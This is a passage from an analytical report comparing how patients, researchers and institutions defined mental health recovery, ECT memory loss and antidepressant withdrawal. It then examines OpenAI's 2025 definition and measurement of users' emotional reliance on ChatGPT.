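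CHIME's reliance on published accounts is a potential weakness. In a 2022 paper summarized in *How Do We Define Recovery?* on Mad in America, a website critical of mainstream psychiatry, Rose wrote that "unrecovered persons cannot get published, it seems". If Rose is right, a synthesis of published accounts will overrepresent people whose lives have improved, compared with those who remain poor, distressed or under compulsion. CHIME has no separate heading for money, housing or freedom from forced treatment, which American focus groups had stressed.

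### Testing recovery training on 27 teams

In *Supporting recovery in patients with psychosis using adult mental health teams (REFOCUS)*, Slade, Bird and colleagues (2015) tested whether REFOCUS, a program that trained staff in these ideas, helped patients recover. They randomly assigned whole community teams in south London and Gloucestershire, because staff who work together would pass the training on to one another. Fourteen teams received REFOCUS on top of usual care for a year, and thirteen continued with usual care alone. The researchers recruited 403 patients with psychosis, who had used mental health services for more than 15 years on average.

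Staff in the program were asked to learn what each patient valued and which treatments they preferred, assess the patient's strengths as well as problems, and organize care around goals the patient had chosen. They received 12 hours of training in recovery, from one professional trainer and one who had used mental health services, and 16 hours of training in coaching. Each team also had £500 for a project unrelated to treatment, on which staff and patients would work as partners.

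The main outcome was the 15-item QPR score, which runs from 0 to 60. After a year the average was 40.6 in the REFOCUS group and 40.0 in the comparison group. The adjusted difference was about two-thirds of a point, which could easily be due to chance. The groups also did not clearly differ in patients' ratings of hope, quality of life, empowerment or satisfaction.

Staff in teams that received the training rated their patients' functioning about seven points higher on a 100-point scale than staff in the other teams did, a difference that remained after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes. But staff knew whether their team had been trained, and those who had been might have expected the program to work. The program was designed to promote personal recovery, yet it raised this clinical rating by staff and did not change patients' own ratings.

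Slade and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the teams never properly carried out REFOCUS. Almost all the training sessions took place, but only 12 of the 36 planned team reflection groups led by outside facilitators did. Only five of the 14 teams ran a joint project: a website, a Christmas party, an information session, a sports day and a three-day outdoor course. Both NHS trusts were reorganizing, morale was low, and many staff left or changed teams. Other explanations are possible. The researchers had shortened the program from 18 months to a year, some comparison teams had probably already had recovery training, and no earlier trial had used the QPR as its main outcome, so the measure may have missed real changes.

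In the teams that took part most fully, staff reported more recovery-supporting behavior, and patients scored 1.6 points higher out of 20 on the interpersonal subscale, the five items that the main QPR score leaves out. REFOCUS may therefore have improved relationships, and the main score could not have shown it. But the researchers ran this analysis after the fact, staff rated their own participation, and the teams that took part most may simply have been better teams. According to the *REFOCUS Final Report*, Black service users showed no improvement in recovery or satisfaction.

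An Australian version of the program, REFOCUS-PULSAR, did better. *A Systematic Review of the Characteristics and Efficacy of Recovery Training* reports a gain of 3.7 points on the QPR, the only positive result among three trials of staff training that asked patients to rate their own recovery. *The effect of Soteria on personal recovery in early episode psychosis*, a 2026 study of a different treatment, explains that the Australian trial could draw on lessons from the English one, and notes that few studies have measured any intervention's effect on personal recovery. The evidence suggests that staff can support personal recovery when their employers give them time and stability, but England made this support national policy before anyone had shown that ordinary teams could provide it.

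Rose suspects a simpler reason for the English result: staff may not have wanted to work this way. The trial cannot show whether this is right, because staff would have skipped the reflection groups whether they were reluctant or overstretched.

### Seven misuses of recovery

Critics of English policy accuse it of co-optation, meaning that an institution adopts a movement's language without making the change the movement sought. Some of recovery's leading supporters agree that this has happened. The ten authors of the 2014 article on misuse came from seven countries, and they included Mike Slade, who led REFOCUS, as well as Mary O'Hagan and Rachel Perkins. Some had personal experience of mental ill-health. They listed seven ways in which services abuse the concept:

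| Misuse | The objection to it |
|---|---|
| Recovery is the latest model | Hiring former patients as peer workers changes little if professionals still set the goals |
| It does not apply to "my" patients | Studies cover people in acute crisis and with many different diagnoses |
| Services make people recover through treatment | Treatment can help or hinder, but the person leads the process |
| Compulsory detention and treatment aid recovery | A review found little evidence that compulsory treatment orders work |
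| A recovery orientation means closing services | Recovery is uneven, so people must be able to come back |
| Recovery makes people independent and normal | People have a right to support, and society should accommodate them |
| People contribute only once they have recovered | Most can work most of the time, and working helps them recover |

Slade and colleagues cite an estimate that courts or clinicians would have to place 85 people under compulsory outpatient treatment orders to prevent one readmission to hospital. They say compulsion works against recovery, which depends on self-determination. The US federal statement had left open whether compulsion and recovery were compatible.

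McWade thinks the distinction between clinical and personal recovery is itself part of the problem, beyond any misuse of the idea, because it leaves medical expertise unchallenged and makes individuals responsible for the rest. Survivors who wanted collective change, including an end to treating distress as illness, fit neither category. McWade also argues that the talk of choice made it easier to pass harsher mental health laws. The dates are consistent with this, but McWade's evidence is policy documents and legislation, which cannot show that ministers would have hesitated to pass those laws without the language of recovery.

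### How self-direction became a reason to withdraw support

The fifth and sixth misuses in the table can combine. Suppose that Ruth hears voices, has a job, and sees her friends each week at a day center for people with mental health problems. Personal recovery means that she directs her own life, and she can still rely on support. But a manager may assume that someone who directs her own recovery should also be self-sufficient.

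Ruth's visits to the center then look like dependency, and her job and friendships look like evidence that she no longer needs it. If she says she has recovered, staff have a stronger case for discharging her, and if she says she hasn't, they can make "moving on" her next goal. Either way, she may lose the center and the friends there who helped her appear well enough to leave.

Peter Beresford, a British professor and psychiatric survivor, argues that something like this happened across the country. In *Including Our Self In Struggle*, he points out that once professionals see someone as "recovered", they may also think that person no longer needs support. Nobody would take away a disabled person's wheelchair because they were getting around well in it. He says that authorities closed day centers "wholesale" and justified this with the user movement's own arguments for desegregation and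 social inclusion. Former members were presumably meant to go to ordinary places such as cafés, which are expensive for people living on benefits and may not welcome someone in visible distress.

Rose describes the same change in attitude. Many service users had thought of day centers as safe places to meet, but services came to see them as encouraging "dependency". Courses on recovery taught that social networks were important, while professionals disapproved of networks made up of other service users. In the 2022 paper, Rose calls this normalization because it tells people "to want what normal people want": a job, a family and independence. Rose found that many Black survivors wrote about healing together instead.

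Mad in America reports that a review of 22 studies found three ideas of recovery among mental health workers. These were clinical recovery, personal recovery, and "service-defined recovery", which follows an organization's financial and administrative priorities, such as cost-effectiveness. Under that last definition, a patient who needs less from the service is making progress.

The Austin group had feared that officials would use individual questionnaire scores to end people's support, but English authorities could end it in the name of recovery without any scores. It is hard to say how much difference the language of recovery made, because Beresford writes mainly from personal experience and an authority that wanted to save money could have closed day centers for other stated reasons. But it gave authorities a justification that service users found difficult to oppose, since their own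 movement had asked for recovery, employment and inclusion.

Some survivors responded by rejecting the word "recovery". Rose cites the group Recovery in the Bin as an example of survivors using closed social media groups to challenge official reforms. Its name is a pun, since "the bin" is slang for a psychiatric hospital. Beresford never accepted the word. After one talk, another service user asked how long Beresford had "been cured". Beresford replied that it was more a matter of getting better at understanding and coping, and later reflected that neither "cured" nor "recovered" described how life felt.

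### Better practice, or a different word

Slade and colleagues respond that services should stop misusing recovery and practice it properly. They accept that a person may gradually need less contact with services, but say the person must agree to any plan to reduce it, get help finding friends and activities elsewhere, and be able to return when necessary. Under those conditions, Ruth could keep her place at the center until she had somewhere else to see her friends.

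The 2014 article also recommends ten kinds of support with some evidence behind them. One is the joint crisis plan, in which a patient and the clinical team agree in advance what should happen if the patient becomes too ill to decide. Trial evidence suggests that these plans can reduce compulsory treatment, so they give patients some influence where the survivor movement most wanted it. Another is peer support. A review of eleven trials with 2,796 participants found that peer workers achieved results equivalent to those of professionals in similar roles. Beresford objects that these jobs have become low-paid assistant posts whose holders have little say over the service. The article raises part of the same concern, warning that peer workers achieve less when colleagues disrespect them or absorb them into ordinary casework.

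Better practice is hard to enforce. Experts can declare that recovery never justifies cuts, but they do not control budgets. REFOCUS also showed that teams short of time and staff may deliver little of a recovery program, even when researchers help them.

*Two Birds, One Stone*, a paper by American professionals, argues that sympathetic professionals "stole" recovery from activists and that activism withered as a result. It proposes that professionals give the word back and instead use "patient-centered care", general medicine's existing term for care that respects each patient's preferences, needs and values. Survivors could then make "recovery" as radical as they liked, and mental health care would no longer have a vocabulary that sets it apart from the rest of medicine.

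If professionals stopped using the word "recovery," survivors and hospital managers would at least no longer use one word for opposite things. The change would not reopen a day center or give a patient the right to refuse treatment, and managers could misuse "patient-centered" in the same way. By its own account, the proposal is arguably more symbolic than substantive, though it rests on the belief that changes in language lead to changes in attitude. Perkins and Repper, who want to reclaim the word, would see little gain in professionals dropping it. If professionals give up the word but keep control of budgets, discharge and compulsory treatment, survivors will be able to define recovery, but no service will have to follow their definition.

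### Whether professionals now agree with users

Many professionals now accept the users' account of recovery, at least in principle. Mad in America's *Global Study Builds Consensus on User-Defined Mental Health Recovery* describes a Delphi study by Georgina Guilera and colleagues at the University of Barcelona. Seventy-eight professionals from all six World Health Organization regions answered three rounds of questionnaires so that the researchers could see where they agreed.

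The professionals agreed that agency, empowerment, safety and informed decision-making were key signs of recovery. They thought self-determination and peer support helped people recover, and they saw social exclusion as the greatest obstacle. Beresford says the closure of day centers caused such exclusion. But Guilera's team had chosen professionals who already favored recovery-oriented work, so we can't tell from the study what a typical psychiatrist or service manager believes. The study also has professionals confirm a definition that, according to the users, each person should be able to set for themselves.

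## Patients' evidence on harm from electroconvulsive therapy and antidepressant withdrawal

Patients are the authority on whether they have recovered in the personal sense, but when they say a treatment injured them, they are also making a claim about cause, which other people can check and may dispute. Complaints about chatbots involve claims about cause too, so disputes over harmful treatment are a closer test of the precedent than the dispute over recovery. In Britain, patients helped change the official account of memory loss after electroconvulsive therapy and of withdrawal symptoms after antidepressants.

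### Asking patients about electroconvulsive therapy

In electroconvulsive therapy (ECT), doctors give a patient a general anesthetic and pass an electric current through the brain to cause a seizure. They use it mostly for severe depression. NICE, then called the National Institute for Clinical Excellence, advises the NHS on which treatments to use. According to its *Guidance on the use of electroconvulsive therapy* (2003), 2,835 people in England had ECT in the first three months of 1999. Of these, 709 were formally detained, and 59 percent of the detained patients did not or could not consent.

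The Royal College of Psychiatrists told patients that over 80 percent of people were satisfied with electroconvulsive therapy (ECT) and that memory loss was not clinically important. Diana Rose, who later helped create the VOICE questionnaire, and four colleagues checked this statement in *Patients' perspectives on electroconvulsive therapy* (2003), a systematic review in the BMJ. A later paper, *Information, consent and perceived coercion*, discloses that Rose and her colleague Pete Fleischmann had received ECT and that a third team member, Jonathan Bindman, had administered it.

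The team found 35 studies of patients' views on ECT and sorted them by who had done the research. Clinicians had carried out 26, and patients had led or collaborated on the other nine. In 16 of the studies, researchers asked whether ECT had helped. Seven of the 35 met the team's criteria for investigating lasting memory loss.

Clinicians were much more likely than patient researchers to report that people had found ECT helpful. According to *Patients' and carers' perspectives on ECT*, a chapter in the Royal College's own handbook, clinicians asked fewer and simpler questions, and asked them soon after treatment. Results were also more favorable when the treating doctor asked the questions in a hospital.

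Patients' answers could depend on when they are interviewed and by whom. A few days after the last session, a patient may still be confused and may not yet have gone home and discovered what they have forgotten. They may also not want to disappoint the doctor who decides when they can leave. But the review could show only an association between a study's method and the benefit patients reported. Some patient-led studies recruited through campaigning groups, whose members probably had worse experiences than most, so part of the difference in reported benefit may come from who took part.

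Between 29 and 55 percent of patients reported memory loss, and the rate was no higher in patient-led studies than in clinician-led ones. Rose and colleagues concluded that at least a third of patients had persistent loss and that the College's statement was "unfounded". Clinicians who asked about memory had been hearing the same complaints, so the College's main mistake seems to have been deciding that the loss did not matter, something patients were better placed to judge.

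Clinicians and user researchers also disagreed about what patients' answers on consent meant. In *Information, consent and perceived coercion*, Rose's team reported that about a third of patients felt they had not freely agreed to ECT, even when they had signed the form. Clinicians who obtained such results took them as a sign that patients trusted their doctors, while user researchers thought they showed that the consent was inadequate.

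Rose's group also tried a 20-question questionnaire that patients had designed. Researchers posted it to 108 people at home six weeks after a course of ECT, and about 41 percent replied. Of the 43 who said whether they would have ECT again, 19 would, 7 possibly would and 17 never would. Thirteen people felt they had been unable to refuse, although only one of them was detained. The low response rate makes the proportions unreliable, but a form that asked only whether treatment helped could not have identified the twelve voluntary patients who thought they had no choice.

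### What memory tests missed

After ECT, people's scores on tests of attention and new learning usually recover within about two weeks. But many patients complained of losing memories from their own lives, which these tests do not measure.

In the interview researchers use most often to test ECT patients' personal memories, the interviewer asks before treatment about events such as the patient's last birthday and last New Year's Eve. After treatment, the interviewer repeats the questions and scores how closely the answers match. Most of the questions concern events more than a year old, although ECT mainly affects memories from the six months before treatment.

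Suppose Helen has ECT in June. In July she scores well on memory tests. She learns lists of words normally, and she describes New Year's Eve just as she did before, partly because she spends it the same way every year. But she cannot remember her daughter's graduation in April, a day she cared about.

Helen's report still does not prove that ECT was the cause. Everyone forgets details with time, and depression itself disrupts personal memory. To separate these causes from ECT, researchers have to give the same interview to similar people who did not have the treatment. Few had done so by 2003. Controlled studies now largely support the patients. Across nine of them, people who had ECT lost moderately more personal memory than the comparison groups, and the loss was greater when doctors placed electrodes on both sides of the head. The four studies with a follow-up of six months or more found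 no sign that the memories came back. Most of these studies were small and did not assign treatment at random, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

### The restriction of 2003

NICE's committee considered 119 randomized trials, 90 of them in depression. The trials showed that ECT worked better in the short term than a sham procedure without current. But NICE noted that no study had adequately recorded users' views or quality of life, and that the scales used did not capture the nature and extent of memory problems. The committee therefore also drew on a review of patients' accounts by Rose's group and on evidence from patient organizations. NICE's *Appendix B. Sources of evidence considered by the Committee* lists ECT Anonymous and the Depression Alliance among these organizations.

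Some patients who gave evidence said that ECT had saved their lives. Others described terror and shame, and called it an abusive invasion of their autonomy. The committee did not try to decide which account was typical. It concluded that memory problems varied, and that for some people they lasted so long that they outweighed any benefit. It restricted ECT to severe depression, catatonia and severe or prolonged mania, and only where other treatments had failed or the illness could be life-threatening. NICE said that the evidence from users "featured significantly" in this decision.

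The Royal College of Psychiatrists appealed before the guidance came out. According to NICE's *Appraisal of ElectroConvulsive Therapy*, the College argued that the trials had included people with moderate depression, so the evidence did not justify limiting ECT to severe cases. It also said that people who had done well on ECT would have to wait until they were very ill to have it again. Finally, it argued that if patients' wishes were paramount, as the committee had written, a moderately depressed patient should be free to choose ECT. A patient attended the hearing on the College's side.

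The appeal panel rejected all of this. It said the committee had been writing about a patient's right to consent to or refuse treatment, not a right to choose any treatment. It also thought that, given the doubts about long-term harm, the committee could reasonably conclude that the risk was worth taking only in severe illness. But the College had a good point about choice, because the restriction protected people like Helen by taking an option away from other patients, some of whom wanted it. *New guidance on ECT looks set to curb its use* (White, 2003) reported that specialists made the same complaint to the press after the guidance was published.

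The patient groups reached only the consultation rung of Arnstein's ladder, since the committee made the decision. But they won a change in what doctors could do, which consumers in the United States had mostly failed to win through the federal definition of recovery. Unlike the recovery movement, they had the advantage that NICE already had to weigh benefits against harms, and its own reviewers could see that the trials had measured one of the harms badly.

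The College also changed its position somewhat. In *College guidelines on electroconvulsive therapy*, Allan Scott, who had represented the College at the appeal, called the finding about memory loss "salutary" and wrote that the College's ECT committee felt it had to heed patients' concerns.

NICE replaced the guidance restricting ECT for depression in 2009. According to GPnotebook's *NICE guidance*, its later advice is that doctors should not use ECT routinely for moderate depression but can consider it when several treatments have failed. This is close to what the College had asked for. According to Mad in America, critics wrote to NICE to object that it had dropped important limits and had not followed up its 2003 recommendation for evidence-based patient leaflets.

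### Was it really a third?

Defenders of ECT have disputed the figure of one third more than the claim that some people lose memories. Meechan and colleagues objected that three of the seven studies behind it did not meet the review's own requirement of a six-month gap after treatment. Two of the others recruited through user and advocacy groups, and some people had probably answered both. Some patients in the older studies had received a type of current that doctors have since abandoned because it affects memory more.

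*A response to yet another defence of ECT* replies that four of the studies asked directly about persistent or permanent memory loss, and their results still ranged from 29 to 55 percent. The highest figure came from people treated three years earlier and the lowest from people treated four to nine years earlier. In the largest study, with 418 participants, 40 percent reported permanent loss of past memories, and most had received ECT more than six years before.

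The long follow-up makes it much harder to dismiss these reports as temporary confusion. But it also means the figures describe ECT as doctors gave it years earlier, so they may overstate the risk today. The reply goes too far when it calls the loss "brain damage". Patients can report that memories are gone but cannot observe the cause in the brain, and NICE found no evidence of damage in six brain-scan studies.

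### From "mild and brief" to months

The dispute over antidepressants concerns far more people. Almost a fifth of people in the United Kingdom and the United States take an antidepressant each year, and half of British users have taken one for more than a year (Moncrieff and colleagues, 2025, *Evidence on antidepressant withdrawal*). Some people who stop feel dizzy, sick or anxious, cannot sleep, or have sensations like electric shocks in the head. Doctors generally thought these symptoms were mild and short-lived. In its 2009 guideline on depression, NICE said they usually passed in about a week.

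People whose experience did not fit this description found one another on the forum Surviving Antidepressants and in Facebook groups. They described symptoms that had lasted months or years and shared ways of reducing a dose very slowly. Many said their doctors had told them that their depression was coming back.

Withdrawal and relapse are easy to confuse, because both can cause anxiety, low mood and poor sleep. Members of these groups pointed out that withdrawal often starts within days of a reduced dose, can include symptoms that depression does not cause, such as the electric-shock sensations, and tends to ease soon after the person restarts the drug. A doctor who believes that withdrawal lasts a week will diagnose any later symptoms as relapse, and the medical record will then seem to confirm that belief.

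In 2017 campaigners petitioned the Scottish and Welsh parliaments to recognise antidepressant withdrawal as a problem. In February 2018 the president of the Royal College of Psychiatrists, Wendy Burn, and a colleague wrote in *The Times* that for the vast majority of patients, unpleasant symptoms resolved within two weeks. A group of academics, clinicians and patients made a formal complaint, citing the College's own survey of more than 800 antidepressant users, many of whom had reported symptoms that lasted longer. The College rejected the complaint.

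Later in 2018, James Davies and John Read published a review online (2019 in print) that quantified the withdrawal symptoms patients had been describing. The College changed its position in May 2019 to acknowledge that some people have severe and long-lasting symptoms. In October, NICE revised its guideline to say that experiences vary substantially and that symptoms sometimes last for months or more. Moncrieff and colleagues attribute such changes to the review. Patients had reported much the same for years, but the College and NICE changed their wording only after researchers had turned those reports into percentages.

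The College then published advice on stopping gradually. Burn helped write it, as did Mark Horowitz, a psychiatrist who had gone through withdrawal himself and learned about slow tapering from an online patient forum. Like Patricia Deegan in the 1980s, Horowitz had both the experience and the professional standing to get it published.

### "Discontinuation", "dependence" and "addiction"

The official term for these symptoms had been "discontinuation syndrome". A 1996 expert meeting funded by Eli Lilly, the maker of Prozac, helped establish the term. Patients and critics objected that doctors say "withdrawal" for alcohol, opioids and tranquilizers, and that a separate word for antidepressants made the problem sound like a result of stopping the drug rather than of the drug itself. Defenders of "discontinuation" argued that "withdrawal" would make people think antidepressants were addictive,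 and might frighten them out of taking a drug they needed.

"Dependence" is harder because it has two meanings. In pharmacology, someone is dependent on a drug if their body has adapted to it and reacts when they stop. In ordinary speech, "dependence" means addiction, with craving and a loss of control over use, and the American diagnostic manual used the word that way for many years. Someone who takes one tablet a day for ten years, as prescribed, and becomes ill after stopping is dependent only in the first sense. Claims that people are dependent on chatbots can conflate two meanings in a similar way.

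The choice of word could also affect what help people received. Recognising that patients are dependent on a prescribed drug strengthens the case for specialist services to help them come off it. But many patients did not want to be treated as addicts when they had only followed a doctor's instructions. In 2019 an official review of prescribed medicines in England said that antidepressants were associated with withdrawal, but did not include them among the drugs associated with dependence. Patients had largely won the argument over "withdrawal", but officials avoided "dependence", which might have led to more spending on services.

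In *Double counting, double standards*, Baethge, Bschor and Henssler (2025) still prefer the older term "discontinuation symptoms" because they consider it descriptive. They accept that "withdrawal" is also defensible, and say that taking patients' problems seriously matters more than the terminology.

### Four estimates of withdrawal

Researchers agree much less about how common withdrawal is. Two meta-analyses followed Davies and Read's review, one by Jonathan Henssler and colleagues in 2024 and one by Michail Kalfas and colleagues in 2025. A smaller 2025 study, *Do withdrawal symptoms predict depression relapse after antidepressant cessation?*, compared a control group with people who had stopped taking antidepressants.

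| Source | Evidence | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davies and Read | Trials, observational studies and online surveys | 56 percent had symptoms, and nearly half of those called them severe | People with bad experiences are more likely to answer surveys |
| Henssler and colleagues | Trials and other studies | 31 percent after an antidepressant, 17 percent after a placebo | Often short treatment and incomplete recording of symptoms |
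| Kalfas and colleagues | Randomized trials | On average, about one extra symptom in the first week | Short treatment and follow-up, and an average can hide severe cases |
| *Do withdrawal symptoms predict depression relapse after antidepressant cessation?* | People who stopped, compared with a control group | Four or more symptoms in 50 percent, compared with 21 percent of controls | The estimated difference could be anywhere from 8 to 72 points |

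The estimates differ most for severe symptoms. Davies and Read's two percentages together imply that about a quarter of people who stop antidepressants have severe withdrawal, while Henssler and colleagues estimate about 3 percent.

Some of the disagreement is about who gets studied. *Discontinuation of psychotropic medication* reports withdrawal symptoms in about 55 percent of people in surveys and in studies where people know they are stopping, and in about 30 percent in double-blind trials, where neither they nor the researchers know. One possible reason for the gap is that surveys attract people who have had trouble. Another is the nocebo effect, in which people develop symptoms because they expect them.

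About one person in six reported symptoms after stopping a placebo. Dizziness, headaches and poor sleep are common, and people notice them more when someone asks about them. Henssler and colleagues therefore subtracted the placebo rate and concluded that stopping the drug causes symptoms in roughly 15 percent of people. Davies and Read's 56 percent includes symptoms that people would have had anyway.

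Moncrieff and colleagues dispute the lower figure, objecting that many of the studies were not designed to look for withdrawal and that some recorded only what patients happened to mention. Participants had also often taken the drug for just a few weeks or months, while many patients take one for years. Moncrieff and colleagues found a higher rate using a smaller set of studies that they considered more suitable. Baethge and colleagues reply that this estimate excluded 97 percent of the patients in the original analysis and ignored the placebo results. Both criticisms are fair, because most of the data concern short-term users and the more relevant data are too few to give a reliable percentage.

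Kalfas and colleagues' average has a different limitation, which is that it can hide a small group of people who have many symptoms. If 100 people stop an antidepressant, and 90 have no extra symptoms while ten have ten each, the average is one extra symptom. Someone who reads only the average might conclude that withdrawal is trivial for everybody, even though the ten people with symptoms would recognize the descriptions on Surviving Antidepressants.

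### Finding a harm and counting it

To show that a harm exists, researchers need some well-described cases that other explanations do not fit. Patients were good at supplying these. They knew which losses mattered, and they noticed that the memories missing after electroconvulsive therapy were personal ones and that antidepressant withdrawal could last longer than the week given in official guidance.

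To estimate how common a harm is, researchers also need to know how many people had the treatment and came to no harm. Patient forums cannot provide that number, because people who stop a drug without difficulty have little reason to join. Surveys of volunteers have the same problem, even when they are large. *An international survey of the relatives and friends of electroconvulsive therapy recipients* (Harrop, Cunliffe and colleagues, 2026) collected responses from 286 people in 22 countries. Depending on the question, between 51 and 73 percent reported memory loss in the person who had ECT. These reports support patients' own accounts, because someone else had noticed the change. But respondents chose to take part, so the survey does not show that over half of ECT patients lose memories.

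Trials, by contrast, count everyone who enters, but they may end too early or leave out the relevant question. Rennwald and Hengartner (2025), in *Post-acute withdrawal syndrome (PAWS) after stopping antidepressants*, searched for research on withdrawal lasting at least six weeks, the kind that patients had complained about most. Only seven of the 1,286 search results qualified. They found little data on how common such withdrawal is, and the one figure they highlight, 15 percent, came from a single small study.

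Official advice now reflects both kinds of evidence. The guideline *Canadian Network for Mood and Anxiety Treatments (CANMAT) 2023 Update* says that up to half of patients may have symptoms when they stop long-term treatment, and that these are generally mild to moderate and resolve within a few weeks. It adds that severe symptoms lasting several months or longer have been reported. It therefore treats the older description as the usual case and the patients' description as a recognized exception, but doesn't estimate how common the exception is.

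A better study would give the patient-written questions to everyone who stops the drug after years of use, include a comparison group that continues it, and follow both groups for at least a year. The rate it found would still depend on whether it counted people with any symptom, four or more symptoms, or symptoms that last six weeks. No statistical test can show which of these deserves a warning on the packet, and people who have been through withdrawal have as much reason as the researchers to help decide.

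## OpenAI's clinician-reviewed definition of emotional reliance

Patients, researchers and official bodies argued for years over which withdrawal symptoms deserved a warning. By contrast, a company can decide on its own how much attachment to a chatbot is too much, and build that definition into its product. In October 2025, more than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, so OpenAI's definition of emotional reliance probably affects more people than anyone else's.

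OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) describes how the company changed ChatGPT's default model for three kinds of conversation: those that suggest psychosis or mania, those about suicide and self-harm, and those that suggest emotional reliance. OpenAI also added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models.

### From a definition to a reply

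OpenAI follows five steps. It first defines the problem by mapping types of potential harm. It then starts measuring the problem with tests, data from real conversations and user research. Next, it has outside mental health and safety experts review its definitions and policies to check its approach. It then reduces the risk by training the model further and changing the product, for instance by adding reminders to take a break. Finally, it measures again and revises.

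Users appear only in the second step, where research on them helps the company understand "where and how risks emerge". OpenAI names only outside experts as reviewers of the definitions. It does not say what the user research involved or whether it changed any definition. Asking users for their opinions would count as consultation on Arnstein's ladder, but only studying their behavior would not count as any rung.

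OpenAI puts its definitions into what it calls taxonomies, which are detailed guides to the features of a sensitive conversation and to the replies the company does and does not want. If a taxonomy said that ChatGPT should not present itself as a substitute for friends, OpenAI would use it to train the model to avoid such replies and to check new replies in testing. The taxonomies also affect how many users OpenAI counts as showing signs of reliance, and the company warns that its estimates may change materially as it refines the taxonomies.

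OpenAI therefore defines the word, chooses the measure, sets the threshold and decides the consequences. In American mental health care, different groups held these powers, so consumers' influence over the meaning of recovery changed little else. Influence over OpenAI's taxonomy would matter more, because changing one sentence in it could alter what ChatGPT tells millions of people.

### Where healthy use ends

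The emotional reliance taxonomy separates "healthy engagement" from "concerning patterns of use". In OpenAI's example, attachment becomes concerning when it seems exclusive and comes "at the expense of" the user's relationships, well-being or obligations. By that standard, long conversations or affection for the chatbot would not be enough without harm to the user.

Most of the harm occurs outside the conversation, which makes it hard to detect. Imagine that Ruth, who hears voices, talks to ChatGPT about them every evening and tells it that she prefers it to people because it never looks alarmed. She still works and sees her friends every week, so her use is healthy by OpenAI's standard. Another user, Daniel, writes the same messages but has stopped answering his friends' calls. His use is concerning by that standard, but ChatGPT cannot distinguish it from Ruth's unless he mentions the calls.

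"At the expense of" is also a claim about cause. If Daniel's friends had drifted away before he started using ChatGPT, it may not have replaced anything and might even be helping him. Daniel would have at least some idea whether that was the case, but clinicians reading the transcript would have to guess.

OpenAI estimates that 0.15 percent of weekly users and 0.03 percent of messages "indicate potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT". That wording would cover Ruth as well as Daniel, so the figures don't show how many people attachment has harmed. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converts the user percentage to 1.2 million people a week and describes them as developing a "potentially unhealthy bond", which is a stronger claim than OpenAI's.

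### What ChatGPT should say to someone who prefers it

OpenAI gives one example of a good reply on emotional reliance. A user tells ChatGPT that they like talking to AIs more than to real people. ChatGPT thanks the user, says it is there to add to what people give them, not replace it, and points out that real people can surprise and challenge them. It says the user can come back at any time but deserves "connection with others too". It then asks what makes these conversations feel easier or better than talking to people.

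The reply is kind, and it neither diagnoses the user nor ends the conversation. But the user has only expressed a preference. The example doesn't mention a neglected friend or a missed day at work, so it doesn't show the harm that OpenAI's own definition requires. The user's sentence begins "That's why", which implies that the example omits earlier messages, and those might have justified the concern.

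The reply also assumes that the user has people who give them good things. To someone whose family is abusive or whose classmates bully them, it could seem to ignore what they had said. Diana Rose objected that recovery services told patients to want what normal people want, and a user who is content with few friends might object to this reply for the same reason.

Platformer's columnist, who discloses that their boyfriend works at Anthropic, criticizes the question that closes the example reply. It keeps the conversation going and invites the user to say what they like about ChatGPT, which is an odd way to reduce their dependence on it. The question could also be useful, because the answer might reveal loneliness, bullying or a fear of being judged. Whether it helps depends on how ChatGPT responds to the answer, which the example doesn't show. People who have received such replies could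 say whether they felt understood or brushed off.

### How much the replies improved

OpenAI reports three comparisons for emotional reliance, and each uses a different yardstick:

| Replies examined | Models compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recent real conversations, by OpenAI's estimate | August 2025 GPT-5 and the updated version | About 80 percent fewer replies that fell short |
| More than 1,000 difficult test conversations, scored automatically | August 2025 GPT-5 and the updated version | Compliance rose from 50 to 97 percent |
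| 507 replies in difficult conversations, judged by clinicians | GPT-4o and the updated GPT-5 | 42 percent fewer undesired replies |

The rise from 50 to 97 percent is the most striking result and needs the most careful interpretation. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), language models did the grading, and the company built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the older model was bound to score poorly. OpenAI warns that these error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

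Clinicians saw a smaller improvement. In their comparison, the new model gave 58 undesired replies for every 100 from GPT-4o. This is compatible with the automated result, which used a different older model and may also have used different conversations. But "97 percent compliant" may not mean that 97 percent of replies would satisfy a clinician.

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners contributed, drawn from a network of nearly 300 clinicians who have practiced in 60 countries. Each did one or more of four jobs: writing ideal replies, analyzing the model's replies, rating their safety and giving general advice. Those who wrote ideal replies influenced the model more directly than an ordinary reviewer would.

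Across the three subjects, clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71 to 77 percent of the time, so in roughly a quarter of cases, whether a reply passed could depend on which clinician read it. Some of that disagreement may be about values, such as how far ChatGPT should steer an adult toward other people, and more clinical training would not settle that part.

None of the three comparisons measures what happened to the users. In the REFOCUS trial, staff ratings of patients improved but the patients' own ratings of their recovery did not. Similarly, ChatGPT could comply almost perfectly with OpenAI's policy without its users becoming any less lonely.

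### Why most flags could be wrong

OpenAI estimates that emotional reliance is rare among ChatGPT's users, so even an accurate detector could be wrong about most of the people it flags. OpenAI acknowledges this problem in a footnote and compares it to testing for a rare disease. The footnote does not give the detector's accuracy, so the figures below are invented, except for OpenAI's estimate of 0.15 percent.

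Suppose that 0.15 percent of a million users, or 1,500 people, are emotionally reliant. Suppose also that the detector flags 90 percent of the reliant users (its sensitivity) and does not flag 99 percent of everyone else (its specificity).

- It flags 1,350 reliant users and misses 150.
- It also flags 1 percent of the other 998,500 users, which is 9,985 people.
- Of the 11,335 people flagged, about 12 percent are emotionally reliant.

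If the company estimated reliance by counting flags, it would get 1.1 percent of users, more than seven times the true figure. For half the flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one in 740 users who are not reliant, instead of one in 100.

How much this matters depends on what the system does after it flags someone. A sentence about the value of friends does Ruth little harm if she does not need it. Moving her conversation to a different model is more intrusive. OpenAI does this with some sensitive conversations, and users who had chosen GPT-4o have protested. A detector that needs stronger evidence before flagging someone would bother fewer people like Ruth but miss more people like Daniel. Clinicians can estimate the harm of missing him, but people whom the system has wrongly flagged know more about the harm of being flagged.

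### How the definition changes the count

The number of people affected also depends on what researchers count. In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (JAMA Network Open, 2026), McBain, Zhang and colleagues applied two definitions of mental health use to the same 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from a public collection.

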